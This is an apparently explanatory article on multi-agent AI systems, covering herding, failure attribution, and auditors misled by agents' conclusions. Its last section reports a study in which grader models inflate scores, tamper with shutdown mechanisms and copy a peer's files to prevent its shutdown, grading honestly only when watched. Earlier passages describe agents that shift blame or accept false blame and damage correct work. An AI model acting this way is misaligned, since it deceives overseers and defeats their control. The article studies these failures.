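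We can calculate the chance of a wrong cascade by considering the components in pairs. Both components in a pair are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they split, which leaves the sides level and passes the decision to the next pair. The group therefore settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A human might then see nineteen or more components on the same side, though the verdict rests on the observations of the two that created the lead.

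The calculation assumes that components weigh the evidence sensibly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured what models actually do. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets chose among the same unknown songs. Using 13 models, they had each agent pick four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents could not see one another's choices. Sixteen groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and eight of these groups saw the most recommended songs listed first.

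Every model herded. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent group did, for 12 of 13 models when the songs were in random order and for all 13 when they were sorted by popularity. The agents' recommendations also moved further from independent judgement than people's choices had in the original experiment, about nine times as far with the random order and four times as far with the sorted one. Models designed to reason step by step herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to real songs while the agents read lyrics.

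Lee (2026) reports the reverse. In a laboratory comparison meant to help explain financial markets, AI herded less than humans did. The two findings need not conflict, because a trader in a controlled experiment can have firmer grounds for resisting a popular choice than a question of taste provides. Disputes in an operation are mostly about facts, so Lee's setting is closer, but neither experiment has components reporting on a shared log.

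Agents can be drawn to the majority's choice even when the question has no right answer. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and then, one at a time, saw everyone else's choices. No one rewarded them for agreeing, yet groups of most models drifted to a single option. The researchers estimated that agents can reach agreement this way in groups of up to about 30 for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, and groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes similar experiments in which pairs of agents earned a reward for picking the same word. Some populations settled on the word that their members had disfavoured when asked individually. Testing an agent alone therefore doesn't show what a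 group of its copies will agree on.

An operator can prevent much of this by having every component file its report before it sees any others. This would not have worsened the majority vote in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, where reconsidering alone worked as well as discussion. Components that hold different facts need to talk, but they can share their observations before any of them says which option it prefers.

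## Agents that vote on which of them caused a failure

Private reports also matter when a team of agents has failed at its task and nobody agrees which agent caused the failure. Deciding this is called failure attribution. Finding a mistake isn't enough, because a failed run often contains several, some harmless and others copied from an earlier step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Someone who starts from the answer could easily blame the program, or whichever agent delivered the answer.

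### Which error counts

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of failure attribution called Who&When. It has 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with that action corrected, all earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps following correctly. The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest decisive mistake.

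The experts applied this definition by reading and discussing the logs, without re-running the tasks. This took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They then talked until everyone agreed. The models they tested did much worse, with best results of 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step. Some methods did worse than guessing.

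Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the culprit differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, and correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the first agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible because the team could still recover until the verifier missed the error. So two auditors can agree on every fact in the log and still name different culprits, unless the operator has decided beforehand which rule applies.

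### How accurate attribution is now

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Ma, Zhu and colleagues already reported finding the right step in up to 36.2% of cases by estimating how much each step contributed to the failure.

Attribution was difficult partly because the logs were incomplete. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its cases can't be attributed reliably from the agents' outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with complete records. Given these records and each task's correct answer, their main method named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method re-run the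 system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Operators who want to trace failures to an agent should therefore store each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

Guo and colleagues published the most recent results in October 2026. Their method uses a model to examine the points where one agent uses another's output, and to check whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) have a model check which types of error the whole log contains evidence of, and only then ask which agent committed them. Both methods have the model work out what went wrong before it names an agent, which is sensible for human investigators too.

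Guo and colleagues' results vary greatly with the kind of failure. *Who&When Pro*, a newer test, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which agent caused each failure. The table compares planted errors with natural ones. All of these results were obtained without using the task's correct answer.

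| Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, automatically generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Natural, Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Planted, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Planted errors seem much easier to find, although the tasks differ between the two sets, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Planting an error can also leave accidental clues. In 636 of 811 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents, comparing one field in the logs with the agents' messages revealed the planted step, so Guo and colleagues had to remove that field.

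On natural failures, the best methods still miss the decisive step about half the time or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, advises keeping humans in failure attribution, and these figures support that advice. People can use an automated verdict to decide where to start reading, but they still need to do the reading themselves.

### How POIROT questions the agents

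In all these methods, an outside reader goes through the log. The reader must understand the agents' field, and a long log may not fit into its context. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a five-phase protocol in which the agents investigate the failure themselves, since each already knows its own part of the work.

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists the components where a failure could start. Besides the agents, these can be software, machines and people. For each one, the model describes what a fault would look like in the log.
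2. Each agent reviews the part of the log in which it took part and writes a private report. It assesses its own behaviour, notes anything odd about the others with evidence from the log, and lists its suspects. The instructions tell it that finding nothing wrong is a valid answer.
3. The agents read a summary of all the reports, which ends with a list of components that several agents flagged. They can then put questions to one another, with a limit of eight model calls each.
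4. Each agent votes privately. It marks every component it holds responsible, and may mark several or none.
5. A program adds up the votes, giving some more weight than others.

### Two accusers against one confession

The weights reflect the idea that an agent knows its own work best, so a confession should count for more than an accusation. If the list has N components, the weight of a vote is

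w = β + ½(1 − d/N),

where d is the number of positions in which the vote differs from a vote against the agent itself and nobody else. The constant β is 0.25, so every vote keeps some influence.

For example, a clinic might have seven possible sources of failure and three agents that vote: a doctor, a chief of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist. If the doctor confesses, its vote has d = 0 and a weight of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If the chief accuses only the therapy robot, its vote differs from a confession in two positions, because the chief marks the robot and not itself. That vote has d = 2 and a weight of 0.25 + ½(1 − 2/7), or about 0.61. If the physiotherapist abstains, the doctor's confession wins by 0.75 to 0.61, whereas a plain count would be a tie. If the physiotherapist also accuses only the robot, the robot's score rises to 1.21 and the confession loses.

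As with the scouts, the two accusers' agreement is good evidence only if they did not both rely on the same faulty report.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues replaced the weights with a plain count, no verdict changed in any of their tests. Each additional accused component lowers a vote's weight by only 1/(2N), which is 0.07 in the clinic, so the weights can reverse a result only when two components are nearly tied. The researchers conclude that the protocol does not need the weights.

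### A clinic and a trading firm

The clinic in the example is one of two test settings that the researchers built under the name BLAME. The clinic's three agents plan therapy for children with cerebral palsy who practise walking with a robot. Failures can also come from the robot, the patient, a parent or the communication channels. All patient data are synthetic. In one planted fault, the doctor reports the child's pain as 1 out of 10 when it was 3.5, and recommends one therapy plan while acknowledging that another was designed for this kind of patient. Other faults involve the robot's sensors or a parent who presses for too many sessions. The researchers planted five faults singly, in nine pairs and all together, and ran each of these 15 scenarios ten times per model.

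The second setting is a trading firm with twelve agents. Analysts report on markets, company accounts, news and social media. Researchers argue for and against an investment, and other agents weigh the risks and decide. A failure can come from any of the twelve agents or from the firm's memory, workflow or data feeds, which makes 15 possible sources. Each run contains one of six planted faults. In one of these faults, the bull researcher, whose job is to make the best case for buying, calls its analysis positive but fills it with warnings that undermine the case.

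The trading sessions also contain real oddities that the researchers chose to leave in. The most noticeable is a data feed that gives the fundamentals analyst (the agent that studies company accounts) financial results from after the simulated date. The feed looks suspicious but did not cause the planted failures.

### What each phase contributed

To see which phases help, the researchers had the agents vote at four points: from the log alone, after writing their own report, after reading everyone's reports, and after questioning one another. They compared these votes with the verdict of a single outside model that read the whole log. They also tested the protocol on 121 Who&When cases. A verdict counts as correct only if it names exactly the right component or components. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

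| Test | Model | Single evaluator | Log only | Own report | All reports | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
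| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

Voting right after the private report was the only condition that beat the single evaluator in all nine rows, by up to 50 points. Writing the report made the votes more selective. When GPT-OSS 20B agents at the trading firm voted straight from the log, they accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 components. After writing a report, 55% accused nobody and 41% accused exactly one component, usually the right one. At the clinic, DeepSeek agents identified the parent's fault in all ten trials after writing their reports, compared with none from the log alone. However, they caught the doctor in only three trials after writing reports, down from seven. On the short Who&When logs, the private report made no clear difference.

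Questioning used the most tokens of any phase and did little good. At the clinic, it lowered every model's accuracy by 13 to 16 points because agents accused innocent components afterward. At the trading firm, it recovered some of the accuracy that two of the models had lost when agents shared their reports, but all three models remained 17 to 35 points below their accuracy in the private votes. With DeepSeek, a trading case took about 3.3 million tokens under the full protocol, compared with 583,000 when the agents voted right after their own reports and 40,000 for the single evaluator.

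### How shared reports misled the trading firm

At the trading firm, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 85% to 36% after the agents read one another's reports. Most reports mentioned the strange data feed, so the summary listed the fundamentals analyst as a component many agents had flagged. The agents kept their own suspect and added the popular one, whereas agents in a cascade drop their own. One bull researcher had reported no anomalies in anyone's behaviour, but after reading the summary it accused both the real culprit and the innocent market analyst.

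Suppose the news analyst has invented a scandal, which was another of the planted faults. Eight of the twelve agents accuse it when they vote privately. Some also name a second suspect, but they name different ones, so the news analyst clearly has the most votes. After reading the reports, all twelve accuse both the news analyst and the fundamentals analyst. The culprit has gained votes, but the two are now tied at twelve each.

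The errors suggest that such ties went to whichever component came first in the list. The market analyst is first and the fundamentals analyst second. With DeepSeek, the committee always identified the market analyst when it was at fault, but for the four faults further down the list it nearly always blamed the fundamentals analyst. If ties explain much of this, part of the fall in accuracy comes from requiring the vote to name a single component. A human who saw the full count would have two components to check, including the one at fault.

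In all nine rows, the agents agreed unanimously more often after reading one another's reports. The rates rose from between 0% and 39% of cases to between 30% and 79%. Accuracy dropped sharply only at the trading firm. At the clinic and on Who&When, accuracy changed little and the difference could be due to chance, probably because no innocent component looked as suspicious as the fundamentals analyst. Sharing reports helped when the popular suspect was at fault. GPT-OSS 20B agents never identified the fundamentals analyst's fault by private vote, but did so in 71% of trials after reading the reports.

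Agents with a hidden profile need to share, but the sharing that did so much harm here included more than observations. The summary also gave the agents everyone's suspects and a list of the most popular ones. None of the conditions had them exchange observations without accusations. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues propose a related test, in which the summary leaves out the list of components that several agents flagged. They also suggest asking each agent for a single root cause, or dividing each agent's vote by the number of components it accuses. Until someone has tried these changes, the safest course is to collect private reports and votes first and to keep them. If the agents then discuss the case, a human can see which of them changed their votes and what they had read beforehand.

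### Is a committee better than an outsider?

The comparison with the single evaluator is less convincing than the comparison between phases. The program that counts the votes names as many components as there were planted faults, a number nobody would know after a real failure. The single evaluator had to work out that number itself, and its verdict counted as wrong if it named the faulty component but also one that wasn't at fault.

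The Who&When results also suggest that the single evaluator was a weak baseline. Most of those cases involve three agents, and picking one at random would be right about 36% of the time, while the evaluator scored between 31% and 40%. Guo and colleagues gave another model the complete log and asked it for the responsible agent and step. It named the right agent in 64.3% of the automatically generated Who&When cases. POIROT's 121 cases come from that group, and its agents scored lower on them with every model and in every condition. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that an outside evaluator is better than the agents involved, but it shows that one need not be worse.

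There is also no test of several outside evaluators voting privately. Averaged over the nine rows, the agents' votes straight from the log beat the single evaluator by about 17 points, and the private reports added another 8.6. Some of those 17 points may come from having several voters rather than from the voters having done the work.

Even so, the single evaluator made errors that an operator should watch for. It almost never detected faults by the doctor, whose work comes first at the clinic. Each model had 60 trials that involved such a fault, and the evaluator found the exact answer in at most two of them. It typically blamed a later component or reported no fault. The full protocol found the exact answer 15 times with each model. The agents also made errors. After questioning one another, GPT-OSS 20B agents missed the correct verdict in all 50 trials that involved the parent, and they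 almost never accused the parent.

### Planted faults and honest voters

Natural failures are the harder test, and the private votes were right only about half the time on those in Who&When. The researchers have also not yet compared the agents' verdicts in the clinic and the trading firm with those of human experts. The protocol starts only after a session ends, which may be too late for the patient at a real clinic.

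No agent in these tests was trying to sway the vote by deception. All received the same instructions to be objective and admit their own mistakes. An agent that wanted to protect itself could report no mistakes in its own work and accuse another agent. If the agents then shared their reports, others might repeat the accusation, and the summary would present it as a suspicion that several agents held.

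Private voting limits the damage, but how much depends on the number of votes cast. The clinic has only three voters, so one dishonest vote can change the verdict. The trading firm has twelve, but after writing their reports, more than half of the GPT-OSS 20B agents accused nobody, which leaves about five votes to decide a case.

The planted fault closest to sabotage was in the bull researcher, an agent that appeared to do its job while working against it. The full protocol identified this agent in 3 of 51 runs. Private votes taken after the agents' own reports did best with GPT-OSS 120B, but identified it in only 24% of trials.

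## An auditor that repeats false accusations

When the agents in a chain work for different companies, nobody may hold a complete log of what went wrong. An investigator then has to rely on the agents' reports, which can include conclusions about who was at fault as well as observations. In a preprint of September 2026, Arslan tested how well an auditor model finds the source of a fault from such reports, and whether the agents' conclusions help it. The auditor learns what the agents noticed only from these reports, unlike in Who&When, which provides logs.

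### Six companies and one defect

The simulated supply chain has six steps: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution and retail. One agent handles each step and files a report. A defect enters at one of the first five steps, either as a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or as a missing record. The 480 basic cases are spread evenly over these five steps, so an auditor that always named the same step would be right 20% of the time.

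Each company has its own server process, which gives its agent only the tools for that company's data. A program passes the paperwork down the chain, including the defect, but the agents never see anything another agent has written. One agent's suspicion therefore can't sway another the way it did at the trading firm, and can affect the outcome only through the auditor. Every case also has an otherwise identical version without the defect, which shows how often the agents and the auditor raise false alarms.

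Arslan originally wanted to know whether agents report fewer problems when they share responsibility for reporting them. Some agents read that flagging anomalies was their own duty, others that it was everyone's. As a control, other versions used the same individual or collective wording about documentation. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies. Combining these options gives 12 versions of each case. With the clean twin, five repetitions and six agents, the experiment took 480 × 12 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 345,600 requests for each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

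The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis that shared responsibility would suppress warnings more strongly as the number of companies grew. The estimated effect was +1.1 percentage points for GPT and −1.3 for Claude, and both confidence intervals include zero. In an unplanned analysis, agents with individual responsibility distinguished defective runs from clean ones slightly better, by 3.8 points for GPT and 5.9 for Claude, regardless of the number of companies. For GPT, most of this improvement came from one very emphatic wording.

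### The auditor follows the agents' suspicions

The auditor was a different model, Qwen3-30B. It read the initial paperwork and the six reports. Each report recorded whether the agent had raised an alarm and, if so, the type of anomaly, the suspected origin and the evidence in free text.

In one test, the instructions said that there might or might not be a defect. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 runs without a defect where all six agents stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of runs with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. It rejected many false alarms and never raised one itself. With Claude agents, it claimed a defect more often after a false alarm (74.7%) than in runs with a real defect (40.4%).

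An auditor that reports only after an alarm is of little use if the agents miss a defect. Arslan screened seven cheaper models for the agents' role, and three raised no alarm in 300 attempts on defective cases.

The wording of the auditor's task mattered too. In an earlier trial, the instructions said a defect had been introduced, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean runs in which all agents had been silent. An investigator, human or model, should therefore settle whether anything went wrong before asking who caused it.

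Every run in the main comparison contained a defect, and the auditor had to name the step where it entered. In 95% of runs it picked a step that some agent had suggested. When a record was missing, the GPT agents blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the gap had arisen. In 59.5% of the runs with GPT agents, no agent named the true origin. Using the agents' reports, the auditor found the origin in only 4.1% of those runs, far worse than random guessing. Using the raw documents, it found the origin in 60.3% of them, so the model was capable of finding the answer.

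### Deleting one clause

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, any of which might explain the gap. Arslan therefore deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports.

Suppose the freight papers list 950 units where all the earlier papers list 1,000. The distributor's agent raises an alarm, describes the shortfall and adds "Suspected origin: step 1". If the agent left out the suspected origin, the auditor would still have both numbers and would have to work out for itself where the papers diverge.

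The table shows how often the auditor named the right step. "Yes" in the second column means at least one agent had named the right step, even if others had named a different one.

| Agents' model | Did any agent name the true origin? | Reports with the clause | Reports without it | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
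| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

With GPT agents, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 41.2 points when all the agents were wrong and lowered it by 14.7 points when one was right. The deletion did not simply make the auditor avoid the agents' suggestions. When an agent had named the true origin, the auditor still chose a step named by an agent in 58.4% of runs, compared with 3.4% when no agent had named it.

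The clause explains much of the failure but not all of it, since the auditor did even better with the raw documents when the agents were wrong. But when Claude agents were right, the auditor did more than 11 points better with the full reports than with the raw documents. An auditor that never sees the conclusions of those close to the work loses the benefit of the good ones.

The deletion test was an exploratory follow-up, so it needed checks. Arslan had run the two conditions two days apart, and the model or its service could have changed in between, but running them again in random order gave nearly the same results. A second check removed the runs in which an agent's free text named the true step or company. This changed nothing for GPT agents, but for Claude agents it removed nearly a third of the runs in which the suggestions were wrong, and the gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points. Agents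 can evidently also write a conclusion into the evidence field, where it remains after the clause is deleted.

### When deletion pays

Whether an operator should withhold the agents' conclusions depends on how often they are wrong. Let q be the share of runs in which no agent names the true origin. With GPT agents, deleting the clause changes accuracy by

41.2q − 14.7(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive when q is greater than 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%. The Claude figures give almost the same threshold, 9.0/(26.7 + 9.0), or about 25%.

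For Claude agents, q was about 27%, just above the threshold, so the gains and losses from deletion should nearly cancel. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% with the clause to 63.5% without it. For GPT agents, q was 59.5%, far above the threshold, and the formula predicts a gain of almost 19 points. The preprint's overall figures rise by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%, but its figures for the two groups of runs don't add up to those totals. Deletion helped GPT agents by either calculation, but the size of the net gain is uncertain.

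The break-even threshold is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 35.3 to 46.9 points for the gain and from 4.9 to 25.5 for the loss. Combining their most extreme values puts the threshold anywhere between 9% and 42%, so an operator whose agents are wrong in a third of cases could not rely on the 26% estimate.

An operator needs past or simulated failures with known causes to estimate q, and the estimate holds only while new failures resemble them. Even the best methods of failure attribution often miss the decisive step in failures that occur naturally, so q could plausibly be well above a quarter.

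### Newer auditors and a second industry

Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and then with new cases from software delivery. In the new cases, six vendors handle source intake, building, testing, static analysis, security scanning and release. Arslan fixed the protocols for both repeats before collecting data, which makes these results firmer than the original finding. The table covers only runs in which no agent had named the true origin.

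| Test | Agents' model | With the clause | Without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% | 23.1 |
| Supply chain, GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 8.5 |
| Supply chain, Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% | 39.0 |
| Supply chain, Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% | 30.5 |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% | 47.7 |
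| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% | 61.1 |

Wrong suggestions caused harm in every test. A more capable auditor was not reliably more independent. GPT-5 did little better than Qwen3-30B with the clause and worse without it.

The harm from deleting correct suggestions varied much more. With GPT agents in the supply chain, it was 30.0 points for one of the stronger auditors and 17.5 for the other, which puts the break-even between 31% and 56%. With Claude agents, it was too small to distinguish from zero. In software delivery, deletion did no detectable harm with either model. Arslan attributes this to the records, which contain enough evidence to locate the defect without the agents' help. An operator should therefore measure both effects on its own cases before adopting a threshold.

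Both settings are synthetic, and only two models played the agents. One person checked a sample of the supply-chain cases and found that all the defects were real and correctly labelled. But in half of the missing-record cases that person rated, it was debatable whether the missing record mattered.

### Do agents shift blame to protect themselves?

An agent that blames another company may be mistaken, or it may be protecting its own. Arslan's raw figures pointed to protection. When each of the six companies handled one step, GPT agents correctly identified where the fault began in 37.2% of cases if it began at another company, but in only 6.1% if it began at their own. For Claude agents, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

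The effect disappeared after controlling for position in the chain. When each company has one step, an agent whose own company is at fault is always at the step where the defect enters. It finds the defect in the papers it has just received, so it reasonably looks for the cause further up the chain. When one company owned all six steps, agents had no other company to blame, yet the accuracy of agents one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the defect had entered. Agents at matching positions scored almost the same with three companies as with one.

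A small bias does appear in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, the study of risky decisions in pairs. After each round, both agents rated their own share of the credit for a joint success or the blame for a joint loss, from 0 to 1. On average they claimed 0.031 more credit than blame, compared with 0.081 for people in the same task. The agents chose the exact midpoint in 74% of rounds. Most of their bias came from the partner who had taken the greater risk, whereas among people it came mainly from the more cautious partner. The experiment used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and assigned the agents their attitudes to risk.

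Li and colleagues found a larger effect when the evidence is ambiguous. In 100 accounts of failures between two agents, switching a model's role between auditor and agent shifted its verdict in the self-protective direction in 23 to 31 accounts, depending on the model, and in the opposite direction in 3 to 10. But when the other party was a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent both as auditor and as agent in 94 of 100 accounts, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-protection.

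Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related leniency in models that check their own work. A model often rated an action as safer or more correct if it had just produced that action in the same conversation than if it saw the same action in a new one. In one test, this made it five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect on its ratings. In the tests by Li and colleagues, assigning the role in the instructions was enough to affect the model's judgment, but those cases were ambiguous. The findings of Khullar and colleagues suggest an easy precaution, which is to have the model assess a failure in a fresh session, where the log is not part of its own conversation.

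Agents also accept blame they don't deserve. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 14 models finish a task correctly or take over correct work, then falsely told them that the work had caused a problem. The agents couldn't access the facts that would refute the accusation, so they should have kept the work and asked for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0% and Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%.

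An agent that accepts false blame can damage correct work. In one case, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, but removed it anyway. Across the 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs, and the damage was greatest when the accusation came from someone in authority. An auditor's verdict would probably carry such authority, so an operator should not let the accused agent act on it until a human has checked it. A confession made in response to an accusation is also weak evidence, which is another reason not to give confessions extra weight in a vote, an approach Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried.

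Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by telling agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that could be checked in the workspace. In tests with two of the models, the share of runs in which agents accepted blame fell from 39.4% to 17.3%, and the share with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%.

These results give an investigator little reason to assume that an accusation is self-serving or that a confession is honest. Asking what the agent could see from its place in the chain is more useful.

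### What to put before a human

Arslan proposes putting observations and conclusions in separate fields rather than deleting conclusions everywhere. The operator can then withhold the conclusions from the auditor and keep them for others who benefit from them.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for investigating faults in heavy-vehicle software that works on a similar principle. A fault ticket often contains somebody's theory of the cause. All the analysing agents get a neutral description of the symptoms, and only one evaluator also gets the theory, with instructions to look for evidence both for and against it. The system then weighs the theory against the analysts' own hypotheses, giving it no special status. It can therefore still use a correct theory without letting a wrong one influence every analyst.

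The auditor's independence also depends on where its evidence comes from. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading auditors' independence. It gives the lowest grade to an auditor that runs on the same model as the audited system and relies on logs the system wrote about itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Arslan's auditors ran on different models from the agents but still repeated the agents' mistakes.

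A human who receives an auditor's verdict may not know that it came from the agents. *XYEval* (2026) found that agents given misleading advice often presented it as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think". The verdict should therefore come with a list of the agents that had already suggested it. If the auditor had read their suggestions, its agreement adds little evidence.

None of Arslan's auditors was human. People can also rely too much on automated advice, so a stated origin may mislead them in the same way. The break-even formula applies to any reader whose accuracy rises with correct suggestions and falls with wrong ones, but the size of those two effects could be quite different in people, because human experts may know, for example, that a certain supplier never handles the part in question.

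The closest evidence from practice is *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), in which engineers at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, assessed AI-written reports on failed overnight tests. They valued the log evidence in a report even when they rejected its conclusion about the cause, but found the reports' stated confidence hard to interpret. A plausible but wrong conclusion could misdirect an investigation, according to the study, which does not measure how often that happened.

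A test with people could borrow its design from *EAIR* (2026), in which agents review an invented 47-minute outage of a payment system. An earlier report blames an outside vendor, but the real cause was an internal change that cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20. The logs show that the internal errors began about two minutes before the vendor's first error, but reviewers see this only if they choose to open them. Each reviewer records a private view before and after investigating, then writes a public report. If half of the human reviewers received the earlier report without its conclusion, comparing the two groups' private views would show how far the conclusion swayed people and whether the logs corrected this.

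Until someone runs such a test, an operator can give the human the observations and the raw record first, ask for a provisional judgement, and then reveal whom the agents suspect. The human can still benefit from a correct suggestion, and the operator can compare the provisional and final judgements to see whether the suggestion changed the human's mind.

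## Models that raise the scores of a model facing shutdown

Arslan's auditors accused innocent companies because the reports they relied on were wrong. A grader can also have the right evidence, recognise that the work fails and pass it anyway. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tests whether models do this when a low grade would lead to another model's shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz ran the study and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They call it peer-preservation whenever one model acts to protect another.

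### The grading task

The scenarios take place at an invented AI company, OpenBrain. One model, the critic, grades the work of another, the peer. The critic learns from company files how well the two have worked together and that the peer will be shut down if it gets a low grade. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the instructions never mention protecting the peer.

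In one scenario, the critic marks 20 of the peer's answers, and the company retires the peer if its score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 12 and the peer got 9 answers right, the critic can save it by marking three wrong answers as right. In another scenario, the critic summarises a year of steady financial losses, which should receive the lowest grade under the company's guidelines. Some models also tampered with the shutdown mechanism during a grading task. In tasks without grading, some moved the peer's files to save them from deletion.

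### Telling a raised grade from a mistaken one

Graders make honest mistakes, so a lenient grade alone doesn't prove that a grader was protecting another model. The researchers therefore used work that clearly fails and measured score inflation against a baseline. Suppose a grader passes failing work in 10% of runs when nothing is at stake, and in 35% when a low grade means shutdown. Only the 25 percentage points above the baseline can be due to the threat.

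They also varied the peer's record, using files that listed a rating of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 for the past collaboration, while keeping the work equally bad. Critics protected even uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more. Poor marking skill therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the results could still reflect a halo effect, in which a grader honestly gives a colleague with a good record the benefit of the doubt.

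A third comparison better addresses the possibility of a halo effect. The critic graded the same kind of work once believing that people were monitoring it and once believing that they weren't. A halo effect should raise the scores in both cases. But some critics graded accurately when they thought they were monitored and raised the scores when they thought they weren't, so they could evidently recognise the right grade.

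The most direct evidence comes from a scratchpad where the models wrote their reasoning after being told that nobody would monitor it. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift its peer above the threshold.

Only the scratchpad can show that a model deliberately inflated a particular grade. The comparisons show that the threat of shutdown changes how often a model passes failing work, but an operator looking at one suspicious pass has no baseline to compare it with. To check it, someone has to read the model's reasoning, if it is available, or mark the 20 answers again.

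### How the models differed

All eight models protected peers in some way. They were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The abstract's figure of up to 99% is the highest rate across all the behaviours, not specifically for inflated grades. Summaries of the study describe the grading results in words instead of giving a rate for each model.

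*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates of every kind of misbehaviour, including misrepresentation. GPT 5.2 misrepresented results at a moderate but consistent rate, whatever its relationship with the peer. *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian news article from tportal, relays the finding that GLM 4.7 relied mostly on deception.

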